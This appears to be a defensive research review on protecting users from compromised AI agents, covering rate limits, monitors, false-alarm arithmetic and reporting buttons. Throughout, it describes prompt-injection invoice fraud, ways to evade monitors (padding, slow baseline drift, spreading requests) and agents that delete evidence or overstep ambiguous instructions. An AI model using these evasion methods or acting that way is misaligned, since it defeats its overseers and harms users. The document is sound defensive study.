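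*“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*, by Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, describes a gentler approach that Google took in Chrome. The browser replaced the usual prompt with a small crossed-out bell that people could ignore. It did this for users who had refused three prompts in a row within 28 days, and on sites whose prompts most people refused. In a ten-day test with more than 40 million users, half of whom kept the old prompts, the change reduced unnecessary actions on prompts by up to 30 per cent. The average share of prompts that Android users accepted fell only slightly, from 20.1 to 19.1 per cent.

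The drawbacks stayed small because Chrome used quiet prompts selectively. In an earlier trial on the beta version, the researchers used them for everyone in the test groups, and acceptance rates fell by 79 to 98 per cent, depending on the design, which makes a quiet prompt close to a refusal. The researchers also measured interruptions, not harm, so the test doesn't show that anyone avoided a bad decision.

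*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rule based on three refusals applied to only 14 per cent of users. Google replaced it with a machine-learning model that predicts whether a user will refuse, which Chrome uses once someone has seen at least four ordinary prompts in 28 days. In a survey of 13,100 people, 84 per cent found the quieter prompts at least moderately helpful. Predicting refusals is a good way to find nuisance prompts, but it would be a poor safety test for an agent's requests, because people tend to accept fraudulent requests that are convincing.

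### Floods of login approvals

Attacks on login approvals are closer to trust exploitation, because the attacker needs the user's consent. Many organisations use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity after the password, often through a prompt on the user's phone with an "approve" button. Anyone who has stolen the password can trigger the prompt repeatedly. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes attackers who send hundreds of prompts in a short time. The user may eventually approve one by accident, out of annoyance or because they think it is genuine.

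A cap on prompts would miss many successful attacks. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* analyses 15,000 attacks from June 2023 to May 2024. Users accepted 5 per cent of them, and most of those who accepted had received between one and five prompts. Very few had received 20 to 50, so a cap of five would have prevented few of these successes. The figures don't show that floods are ineffective, because attackers seem mostly to have sent a few prompts and moved on to the next person. They also timed their attempts well. In the United States, attempts peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people were logging in anyway.

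Counting prompts can still help to detect an attack. Okta's *Everything is Yes* gives security teams a search query that counts the prompts and approvals for each user and session over up to ten minutes. A sudden series of prompts suggests that someone has the password, so the best response is to replace it. Weinert explains that Microsoft's system raises a user's risk level when a suspicious login fails at the approval step, and that an organisation can set it to require a new password automatically. The attacker can then no longer trigger prompts with the old password. With a compromised agent, the equivalent would be to find and remove the poisoned document, since a cap alone leaves the agent under the attacker's influence.

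With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the user must type into the phone app to approve the login. Someone who didn't start the login has no number to type, so the attacker gains nothing by sending more prompts. According to Weinert, number matching eliminated these attacks in live customer environments when Microsoft combined it with details of the login's location and the app involved. ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reports that Microsoft has since made number matching compulsory for all push notifications in its Authenticator app. An attacker can still try to pass the number to the victim in another way, such as by phone.

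Number matching doesn't transfer well to agents. It works because the attacker and the user are looking at different screens. An agent's user is already looking at the screen where the agent writes, so a compromised agent could tell them which number to enter. The user has also started the task, so a harmful request can look like one more step in it.

### What agent products limited in 2026

The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's server ask the user for information through the client, the application that runs the agent. Under the June 2025 text of the Model Context Protocol (2025), clients should limit the rate of these requests, but the security rules don't specify a maximum rate. A later draft, the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation*, has no rate limit in its main list of security considerations. If the user closes a question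 without answering, the server may ask again later. The draft bars servers from asking for passwords or payment credentials through a form. They must instead send the user to a web page, which the client may open only with the user's consent.

Another rule, the Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, lets a server question the user only while it is handling a request from the client. This resembles Firefox's rule about clicks but is weaker, because the client may have sent its request when the model decided to use a tool, without any action by the user. The rule stops a tool from asking questions unprompted, but a compromised agent can get around it by calling the tool.

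In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, an automated check reviews actions in the user's place. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is nearly the opposite of a lockout, because the user gets more prompts just after the agent has tried several things that looked dangerous. It also gives the decision to a less reliable reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked only 13.6 per cent. The fallback makes sense when the check is wrong and the user needs to get on with the work, but if an attacker is steering the agent, pausing it would be safer.

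Neither the protocol's security rules nor Anthropic's announcement limits how many questions an agent may ask its user in an hour.

### How attackers get around limits

OWASP acknowledges that rate limits don't affect attacks that need only one try. The phishing link that poses as a security update is an example. A patient attacker can also stay under the limit. If the agent makes requests only during an eight-hour working day and the bucket refills overnight, the example bucket lets through 11 requests a day, or 55 in a five-day week. If each request has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 per cent. The limit spreads a one-day attack over a week, which helps only if somebody notices the attack in that time.

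An attacker in a hurry can instead spread the requests across several agents. Five agents with a bucket each can ask the same user 55 questions in a day, so the limit should apply to the user and not to each agent. In *Threshold based HITL in MCP*, realarcherl, a programmer who built a simple counter for agent tools, notes two similar gaps. A new session resets the count, and activity spread over several servers might never reach the threshold on any of them.

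Attackers could stay within individual limits by spreading their requests across many users. They did something similar with passwords. According to Cisco Talos, when defenders began locking accounts after repeated wrong guesses, attackers turned to password spraying, in which they try a few common passwords on many accounts. A poisoned document could have the same effect if the agents of 1,000 employees read it and each made one harmful request to its user. If 5 per cent of the users approved, the attacker would get about 50 approvals without exceeding any individual limit. OWASP recommends also capping total use across all users to defend against such attacks.

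Limits also encourage agents to ask for more at once. An agent that can make only a few requests has a reason to put twelve payments into one, and a user can more easily miss a fraudulent payment among eleven real ones. The agent can also ask for a standing permission, which removes the need for further approvals. Users grant these readily. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The software can counter both tactics by deducting one token for every action in a bundle and refusing standing permissions for sensitive requests. However, larger requests are not always worse. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, although they may have rejected many plans for reasons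 unrelated to safety.

Finally, an attacker can use the limit against the user. If a compromised agent spends all its tokens on trivial questions, a legitimate question, such as one about a payment due that day, can't get through. A lockout is even easier to abuse, because three absurd requests may be enough to disable a useful function. OWASP describes a related attack on systems with several agents, in which a stream of high-priority tasks keeps the security agents from dealing with real threats.

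Giving each tool and type of request its own allowance limits the damage, because a flood of requests from one tool then uses up only that tool's allowance. Developers may also want to exempt urgent warnings, but then ordinary code has to decide what counts as urgent, or a compromised agent will label all its requests urgent.

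## How can a monitor recognise a suspicious request?

Unlike a rate limit, which only counts an agent's requests, a monitor examines their content and raises an alarm when one looks wrong. In recent tests, monitors usually caught between three quarters and nine tenths of the attacks planted by researchers. Their main weakness is false alarms, because real attacks are so rare that most of the requests flagged by even a fairly accurate monitor would be harmless. A monitor does much better if it watches only a few kinds of sensitive request and can check them against a record that the attacker can't change.

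### From an event to an alarm

Monitoring starts with a log. OWASP recommends recording each tool call with its inputs, its target and whether a person approved it. The agent shouldn't be able to modify the log, since a compromised agent might delete the evidence. To detect trust exploitation, the log also needs to include the agent's messages to its user, where a request for a password would appear. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, recommends labelling content with its source as it enters the system.

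The software next extracts features, the properties on which the monitor bases its judgement. Useful ones include what the agent is asking for, who would receive the money or data, where the information came from, whether the request fits the user's task, and which tool calls came before it. Stated urgency is another, but it is weak evidence on its own. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation by language models, counts phrases such as "must act immediately" as signs of false urgency, but a real deadline can produce the same words.

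The monitor then turns the features into a score and compares it with a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. Shi and colleagues propose a score that divides trust by risk:

score = (*T*_B × *T*_I) / *R*_P

*T*_B is the trust placed in the agent's information, *T*_I the trust placed in its plan, and *R*_P the damage the action could do. Suppose a developer rates the plan to pay an invoice at 0.9 and the risk at 0.6. The score is 1.5 if the account number comes from the supplier file, rated 1.0, but only 0.6 if it comes from an unverified email, rated 0.4. The sensible plan can't make up for the poor source because the formula multiplies the two kinds of trust. Someone still has to choose the ratings, and a generous rating for email would let the fraud through.

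In this scheme, the software allows an action with a high score, asks the user to confirm one with a middling score, and blocks one with a low score. A monitor can also simply record the event, alert a security team or temporarily tighten the agent's limits.

### Four ways to check the invoice

The simplest monitors use fixed rules. In the invoice fraud, ordinary code could flag any bank account number in the assistant's replies that doesn't match the supplier file. This works however the attacker words the email, as long as the file is correct. Requests for credentials are even easier to handle. An agent rarely has a good reason to ask for a password in a chat, so the developer can forbid such requests altogether.

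Rules work less well when the same action can be harmless or harmful. Shi and colleagues note that an agent with permission to read email could summarise meeting notes or extract password reset links. They also prove that no program can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will stay within its permissions. They imagine an agent that runs another program and deletes important files only if that program finishes. A perfect checker could then tell whether any program ever finishes, which is known to be impossible. A monitor can still be useful if it judges each action as the agent proposes it.

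*Sapien* (2026) tests a rule engine of the same name that takes an agent's earlier actions into account, on the assumption that a hijacked agent will do anything the rules allow. On AgentDojo, a test set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, Sapien blocked 93 to 95 per cent of 949 attacks, while a simple list of permitted tools blocked 83 to 87 per cent. On Toolathlon, where the attacks used tools that the user's task also needed, Sapien blocked 65 per cent and the list 32 per cent. On each test set, more than four fifths of the attacks that got past Sapien could be distinguished from harmless behaviour only by their meaning. A payment made with the right tool to the wrong account could easily be one of these attacks.

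A monitor can compare each request with a statistical baseline of what is normal for a particular user or agent. Suppose the assistant has given out the same account number for a supplier eleven times in a year. A different number the twelfth time would stand out, even if the company kept no supplier file. Suppliers do change banks, so the difference is a reason to check, not proof of fraud. The reviewer also needs to know why the monitor flagged the request. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Argos that helps with this by having language models write readable rules for spotting anomalies in data collected over time.

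Other monitors learn the order in which an agent normally uses its tools. *TraceAegis* (2025) looks for tool calls that come in an unexpected order or don't fit together logically. When an employee asks for a supplier's account number, the agent might normally open the supplier file and then answer. A monitor could flag an answer that followed a search of the mailbox alone. This check fails if the agent always searches both the mailbox and the file, because honest and fraudulent answers then follow the same steps.

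Finally, a second language model can act as a judge. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), an open-source set of safeguards from Meta, includes a judge called AlignmentCheck, which reads the user's request and the agent's actions so far and checks whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It would flag an agent that was asked to book travel but started sending private data to an unknown address. For the invoice, a judge could read the question, the answer and the retrieved documents, and check whether the account number comes from a source that an accountant would accept.

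But the instructions in the poisoned document can manipulate a judge that reads it. AlignmentCheck avoids this by not reading what the tools return. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same choice for the model that reviews Claude Code's actions. Anthropic also hides the agent's own messages from that model, so that a claim such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier" can't influence its decision. Limiting what the judges read makes both harder to manipulate, but neither would detect the wrong account number, because the only action in the invoice fraud is a search that the employee's question called for.

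### What tests have measured

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trained detectors on RAS-Eval, a collection of sessions in which agents worked with calendars, files, databases and web searches. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested AlignmentCheck with two language models on recorded sessions from AgentDojo and on AgentDrift, a set of artificial sessions. Anthropic tested auto mode mainly on its employees' use of Claude Code.

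| Detector | Test data | Attacks or dangerous actions caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak's neural network | RAS-Eval | 77% | 10.7% |
| Zavrak's decision trees (XGBoost) | RAS-Eval | 93% | 7.1% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90% | 17.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 85% | 22.1% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% |
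| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31.3% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Real actions by Anthropic's agents | 83% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code auto mode | Artificial data leaks | 94% of 1,000 | not measured |

None of these tests covers agents asking real users for secrets or payments. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, in which auto mode blocked 89 per cent of planted commands. Anthropic also reviewed real sessions flagged by its safety systems. It found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

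Auto mode has by far the lowest false positive rate in the table, and Anthropic measured it on real work. The 83 per cent figure is much less certain because it rests on 52 actions, and the true figure could plausibly be from 70 to 91 per cent. Those actions were also all cases where the agent overstepped while trying to help, with no attacker involved.

A monitor that does well on one dataset may do poorly on another. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of harmless sessions that AlignmentCheck flagged was eight times as high on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo. Detectors trained on example attacks did even worse when the data changed. Abbasi and colleagues trained five on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where none could tell attacks from harmless sessions better than chance. One of the same designs had done almost perfectly when trained on AgentDojo itself, because five fixed phrases that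 a real attacker would have no reason to use appeared in 99.6 per cent of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless sessions.

Zavrak's results show that small changes are hard to spot. The neural network caught 87 per cent of attacks that altered both the input to the agent's tools and the output. It caught only 21 of 57 (37 per cent) when the input alone changed, such as when one file name was swapped for another. An agent that pays an invoice into the wrong account would look much like this, because one account number replaces another.

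There is less evidence on detecting manipulation in conversation. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, most research has measured how AI systems manipulate people rather than tried to intervene while it happens. *AI Watchdog* (2026) ran a classifier during live conversations between study participants and a chatbot with scripted manipulation. Human coders found the intended manipulation in only 88 per cent of the scripted turns, and also found manipulation in 2 per cent of the turns meant to be neutral, so a classifier that matched the script perfectly would still make mistakes.

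### When the attacker adapts

Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of agent monitors and found only one that tested what happens when an attacker tries to evade the detector. In their own experiment, they added 1,200 characters of padding to the text an attacker had planted in AgentDrift sessions. Detection fell from 77 to 3 per cent for a simple statistical model and from 68 per cent to zero for a model of action sequences. The detectors had learned that attacked sessions tended to contain short tool results, which an attacker can easily lengthen. The researchers didn't test whether the padded text would still fool the agent.

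Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for attacks that auto mode would miss. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo had kept some of these attacks secret, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the known ones.

In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, the company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence of the monitor's effect, because on average only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against the same models without it. The results for OpenAI's coding agent Codex are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8 per cent when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. The reviewer therefore stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise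 have worked. However, Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older Claude model, and attacks designed for Codex and its reviewer might have succeeded more often.

A determined researcher can still bypass these defences. Three weeks after Anthropic published these results, Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) reported an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80 per cent of the time.

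### Mistaking a request for permission

A judge can recognise a dangerous action and still allow it because the user seems to have agreed. Anthropic found this in most of the misses it examined. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

*ScamWorld (2026)*, a test of web agents on fraudulent sites, found the same mistake in the agents themselves. Of the 354 deceived agents that voiced a concern, 317 justified going ahead by citing the user's request. Agents that had raised a concern still went ahead in 23 per cent of cases involving payments, but in under 1 per cent of those involving credentials, card details or access to a digital wallet. If monitors share this weakness, they will be better at protecting passwords than at stopping fraudulent payments. A user who asks an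 agent to buy something has agreed to some payment, and the judge has to work out whether that agreement covers the payment in question.

Larger models may handle this better. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether models used as safeguards take authorisation into account. The small model Qwen3.5-9B judged both halves correctly in four of 24 test pairs, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B did so in 23. Vague instructions remain difficult. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test in which auto mode, with an earlier Claude model, missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond ambiguous instructions. Some of the 142 actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets certain kinds of action through without a check, but the classifier still missed 70 per cent of those it did check.

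Trust exploitation makes the problem worse because the attacker may persuade the user to request the harmful action. When *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode with instructions placed in the user's own input, auto mode allowed every action. Respecting the user's wishes is usually right, but it does not protect a user who has been deceived. Since August 2026, Anthropic has described a category of actions that auto mode is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A firm prohibition like this is safer for a deceived user than a judgement about whether the user consented.

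### Why most alarms are false

Suppose agents make a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A monitor detects 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, is 95/10,094, or 0.9 per cent. A security team would have to investigate about 106 alarms for each attack it found.

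In general, if *π* is the share of requests that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about systems that detect intruders in computer networks, and it applies equally to agents. Many published results look better than they are because attacks made up a large share of the test cases, between 16 and 86 per cent in the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed. One of the detectors they tested caught 77 per cent of attacks and flagged 19 per cent of harmless sessions. Its precision would be 80 per cent if half of all sessions were attacks, but only 7.6 per cent if 2 per cent were.

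For half of the alarms in the example to be genuine, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 95 of the 999,900 harmless requests a day, a false positive rate of just under 0.01 per cent. If a monitor flags none of *n* harmless requests in a test, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming a rate below 0.01 per cent would therefore take about 30,000 harmless requests with no false alarms. Anthropic used only 10,000 tool calls, and Abbasi and colleagues had only 825 harmless sessions in their main AgentDrift test.

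Restricting the monitor to sensitive requests helps far more than modestly improving its accuracy. If one request in a hundred is sensitive and all the malicious requests are among them, the monitor checks 10,000 requests a day instead of a million.

| What the monitor checks | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 requests | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
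| All 1,000,000 requests | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 sensitive requests | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10,000 sensitive requests | 3.3% | 95 | 327 | 23% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it, because a harmless request for a payment looks more like an attack than a harmless question about the weather. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, one detector flagged 12 per cent of ordinary harmless sessions but 39 per cent of harmless ones that resembled attacks, about 3.3 times the rate. A monitor with a narrower scope also misses every attack outside it. If half of the attacks were bad advice in ordinary answers, the monitor could catch at most the other half.

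Another way to reduce false alarms is to check suspicious events twice. Auto mode starts with a quick filter, which flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower check then examines only the flagged actions and cuts that share to 0.4 per cent. However, it also raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. At those final rates, a monitor in the example would still raise 83 true alarms and about 4,000 false ones.

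Whether a precision of 2 per cent is acceptable depends on what happens after a false alarm. In auto mode, the agent usually tries a different approach, so it could be. It would not be if every alarm interrupted a user or needed an investigator, because people soon learn to ignore warnings that are nearly always wrong.

### New users and patient attackers

A monitor that relies on past behaviour has no history to compare a request with when the user or agent is new. It can start with fixed rules or a baseline from similar users, but these fit less well and will probably cause more false alarms.

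New tools cause a similar problem. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools from a sequence model, its false positive rate rose from 4.5 to 74 per cent. Training the model with some tool names randomly hidden kept the rate between 5 and 7 per cent, so developers can prepare a monitor for tools it hasn't seen. A company should still test the monitor on its own traffic before relying on the alarms.

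Attackers can also change the baseline slowly. Suppose a monitor flags any payment of more than twice the running average, and updates the average after each payment as

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × latest payment

An attacker who always requests exactly twice the average never triggers an alarm, and each payment raises the average by 10 per cent. An average that starts at $200 passes $2,000 after 25 payments, and the monitor then accepts payments of more than $4,000. Genuine payments in between would slow this down but might not prevent it.

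A fixed ceiling stops the drift at a known point, and comparison with an older baseline can reveal it. The monitor can also learn only from confirmed events. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) describes a similar method for web applications, where attackers try to open other people's records. Its detector quarantines new evidence so that an attacker's requests don't affect its baseline for normal access. Nobody has shown that this works as well for agents. It would also make a monitor slower to adapt to legitimate changes, so a supplier's new bank account would keep causing alarms until someone confirmed it.

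An attacker who imitates normal requests doesn't need to shift the baseline. If a fraudulent invoice is for the usual amount and arrives on the usual day of the month, a statistical monitor has nothing to flag except the account number. The best defence is to check the account details outside the agent's reach, for instance by calling the supplier on a phone number already on file. OWASP also mentions canaries, which are decoy data or access that no legitimate task requires. An agent that uses one is almost certainly doing something it shouldn't, so false alarms should be rare. However, canaries only catch attackers who look for data or access, which the sender of a fraudulent invoice doesn't need to do.

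### Bad advice and ordinary logs

Monitors that look only at actions will miss an agent that harms its user through advice. To catch the invoice fraud, a monitor has to treat the agent's answer as an event and compare any important facts in it with a trusted source.

This works for account numbers, prices and other facts recorded elsewhere, but much less well for judgements. If hidden text in a CV makes an agent recommend the wrong job candidate, as in the HAT-Lab experiment, no file contains the right answer. The monitor could search the CV for hidden text, or run the agent again without that text and see whether the recommendation changes. These checks look for a cause of bad advice but can't establish that the advice is good.

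### The privacy cost

A monitor that reads conversations may see medical details, salaries and messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. Hiding the content from the monitor would protect people's privacy, but Zavrak's results suggest that it makes detection much worse. When the neural network could read what passed between the agent and its tools, it scored 0.917 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It scored 0.640 when it had only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for each input.

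A monitor may need only a partial view to catch some attacks. AlignmentCheck reads the user's request and the agent's tool calls but not the emails or files the tools return, and it still scored about 0.93 on AgentDojo on the same scale. Leaving out what the tools return also keeps most third parties' messages out of the monitor. This approach suits cases where an agent sends data to a stranger, but not the invoice fraud, because the evidence is in the email.

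The monitor can check whether a fact such as an account number has changed without storing the fact itself. OWASP suggests logging hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. The same account number always gives the same hash, so the monitor can compare hashes instead of numbers. An ordinary hash offers weak protection here, because someone who obtained the log could try every possible account number until one matched. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

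Companies can also limit how long they keep logs and who may read them. But investigators need old records to trace an attack, and OWASP notes that some European rules, including the EU's AI Act, call for companies to keep certain records for years. Asking for consent respects users' choices, but a review's results may not hold for users who decline. Anthropic, for example, drew the sessions for its safety review only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

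## What does one-click reporting of a suspicious interaction achieve?

A reporting button mainly protects other users. Someone who clicks it has already noticed a problem and could refuse the request, but the report may reveal an attack that is about to reach hundreds of colleagues. Users can also notice things that no monitor could look up. For example, an employee may have spoken to a supplier that morning and heard nothing about a new bank account. The evidence on how people use such buttons concerns phishing emails, so it applies to agents only by analogy.

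### From the click to a decision

The click should first save the evidence. A report should include the relevant part of the agent's logs, any action waiting for approval, the documents and websites the agent read, and the versions of the model and its tools. In the invoice fraud, for example, investigators need the poisoned email as well as the conversation.

The software has to collect all this automatically, because people leave things out. *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) examined 50,000 emails that employees reported over 15 months. In 2.5 per cent of cases, the report didn't contain enough information to judge the email, mainly because the employee had reported it the wrong way, for example without attaching it. The form also shouldn't ask users to name the type of attack, because many participants in *Are You Sure?* sensed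 that something was wrong but couldn't say what.

The same click should pause the task and hold back any payment, message or deletion that hasn't happened yet. This does little harm if the user is mistaken, so a single report is enough to justify it. Suspending the agent for a whole company is far more disruptive and needs more evidence. A pause can't undo a completed transfer or a password leak, so the next screen should tell the user to call the bank or change the password. It can also ask for permission to send the conversation to the vendor, since the conversation may include other people's messages.

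Next, the software groups reports that seem to concern the same attack, so that forty reports of one poisoned document become one case. Doing and colleagues grouped emails by title if they were sent within two days of each other. An agent may word its answer differently for each user, so it makes more sense to group reports about agents by source document, payee, web address or tool.

Much of the sorting of reports can be automatic. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a company that put reported emails through slower and stricter checks than its ordinary filter used. Employees reported 7,191 real emails in 15 months. IT staff had to decide only 689 of these themselves, or about 1.5 a day, and they overruled the automatic result 50 times.

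If a report proves correct, the company can block the document, web address or payee for all its agents. Its logs should also show which employees' agents have already read the document, so it can warn those employees. At the bank that Doing and colleagues studied, an outside company judges each reported email, tells the employee the verdict and alerts the team that runs the email filters.

An administrator can also block an entire agent. *Yuwu9669P1* (Asböck, 2026) describes a suspicious agent offered for Microsoft 365 Copilot. If a company blocks it, employees can still find it in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting app, but they can't add or use it in Copilot. Other companies would have to block it themselves or wait for Microsoft to remove it.

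### Keeping the button out of the agent's reach

If users had to report an agent through its own chat, a compromised agent could say it had filed the report and do nothing. Ordinary code should therefore display the report button, copy the protected logs and send the report through a channel the agent can't use. The report shouldn't rely on the inbox, because an agent can delete evidence there, as one did in HAT-Lab's email task.

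A compromised agent could also show a fake button, such as a link labelled "Report this" that leads to a phishing site. The real button should always appear in the same place, outside the area where the agent writes. An agent that controls the whole screen might click the real button itself, so the software should accept only input from the user's own mouse, keyboard or touchscreen. The agent could still talk the user out of reporting, for instance by claiming that the odd request is a known bug.

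Reported material is still dangerous when it arrives. A language model that sorts the reports will read the same hidden instructions, so it should have no tools that could do damage. But a reporting system that rejects dangerous material defeats its own purpose. In *From Victims to Defenders*, Sun, Kokulu and colleagues (2024) found two companies that asked the public to forward phishing emails, but whose mail filters rejected the forwarded emails as suspicious.

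### What phishing reports show

The experiment by Lain and colleagues ran from July 2019 to October 2020. The company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, who could report them with a button in Outlook. They reported 11,035 of the 117,864 emails, or 9.4 per cent. About 10 per cent of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email's delivery, 20 per cent within 15 minutes and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour.

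Employees continued to report at a steady rate throughout the 15 months. The researchers conclude that people don't tire of reporting if it is easy. But each participant received a simulated email only about once every two months, so people whose agents behaved oddly every day might give up sooner.

According to Lain and colleagues, 68 per cent of reports were accurate, or 79 per cent if reporting spam counts as correct. These figures seem to include the simulated emails, which made up about 60 per cent of all reports. Of the 7,191 real emails reported, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, so at most 1,289 (18 per cent) were malicious. The bank's employees did better, with about 34 per cent of the real emails they reported being malicious and 45 per cent harmless.

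Reporting can be worthwhile even when few reports are correct, if each correct one leads to many similar emails. In the last five months of the experiment, employees made 918 reports of real phishing. The researchers searched for similar emails and found 252 campaigns containing 28,830 emails. They didn't measure how many of these emails the company could have stopped before someone opened them.

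*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) covers 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff reported 5.6 per cent of them and clicked on the link in 12.5 per cent. Those who had reported one email reported the next 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for those who hadn't. This may be because reporting becomes a habit, or because some people are more conscientious. Either way, an organisation seems to depend heavily on a small group of regular reporters, and an attack on a department that has none could easily go unreported.

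### How many people are exposed before a lock

Suppose the software locks a source, such as a document or website, after *k* reports. If each exposed user independently reports it with probability *q*, the lock comes after an average of

*k* / *q* exposures.

HAT-Lab's noticing rate with a general notice was 8.6 per cent. If we assume that a fifth of those who notice also report, *q* is 0.086 × 0.2 = 0.0172. A lock triggered by three reports would then take an average of 3/0.0172, or about 174, exposures. With an interrupting alert, which had a noticing rate of 25 per cent, the average would fall to 60.

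| Basis for the reporting rate | Exposed users who report | Average exposures before one report | Average exposures before three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT-Lab with a general notice, if a fifth report | 1.7% | 58 | 174 |
| HAT-Lab with an interrupting alert, if a fifth report | 5.0% | 20 | 60 |
| Simulated phishing at the university | 5.6% | 18 | 53 |
| Simulated phishing at the company | 9.4% | 11 | 32 |

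The phishing figures suggest that the assumption behind the first row may be too pessimistic. However, employers have spent years teaching staff to look out for phishing, and people have had much less practice at suspecting their own assistant. Two thirds of the participants in the study by Lain and colleagues also saw a warning on the simulated emails.

In the first row, about 159 of the 174 people would have noticed nothing before the lock, though some of them might not have acted on what the agent told them. The number of exposures before the third report would also vary a lot, and about one time in ten it would exceed 300.

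Delays make the harm worse than the formula implies, because it counts exposures and assumes that people report at once. Suppose 1,000 employees simultaneously receive an answer based on the same poisoned document. At a reporting rate of 1.7 per cent, about 17 will eventually report it. If they are as quick as the employees who reported phishing, the third report will arrive after about 15 minutes. The lock would then protect employees who hadn't yet acted on the answer, and anyone whose agent read the document later.

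Locking a source after one report instead of three would cut the average number of exposures by two thirds, but it would let any mistaken user block a useful document for everyone. A company could instead add a warning after the first report and lock the source after the third. It could also have someone review the first report immediately, which would be manageable if reports were as rare as in the company experiment.

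### Why reports rarely stop an attack on one person

If an attacker targets only one employee, nobody else can report the attack or benefit from a lock. The employee's report can still pause a payment, but only if they become suspicious in time. A report made after the payment may help the bank recover the money, and the saved evidence may show how the attack worked.

Small groups are nearly as exposed. If an attack reaches 20 people and each has a 1.7 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of three or more reports is about 0.5 per cent. With 1,000 people, at least three reports are practically certain. The real phishing campaigns that Lain and colleagues found averaged about 114 emails. An attack of that size on agents would produce about two reports at the 1.7 per cent rate, too few to trigger a lock, but about 11 at 9.4 per cent.

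An attacker can also make a large campaign look like many small ones by giving each victim a different document, sender and account number. The reports would then have little in common, so the software might never group them. The simulated emails in the company experiment imitated broad campaigns, so the encouraging results on speed don't show that reporting would work against personalised attacks.

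### Mistaken and malicious reports

Some harmless messages look just like attacks. In December 2022, many of the bank's employees reported a genuine email that told them to change their expired passwords within 60 minutes. Users would probably also report an agent that passed on such a message. Doing and colleagues point out that malicious and harmless emails share many features, so a company that wants reports of the malicious ones has to accept reports of harmless ones too.

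This is why a lock should count reports about the same source, not all reports about an agent. If 10,000 people use an agent each day and one in 1,000 reports it by mistake, the agent will receive ten false reports a day. A rule that suspended the agent after any three reports would suspend it every day, even if nobody attacked it.

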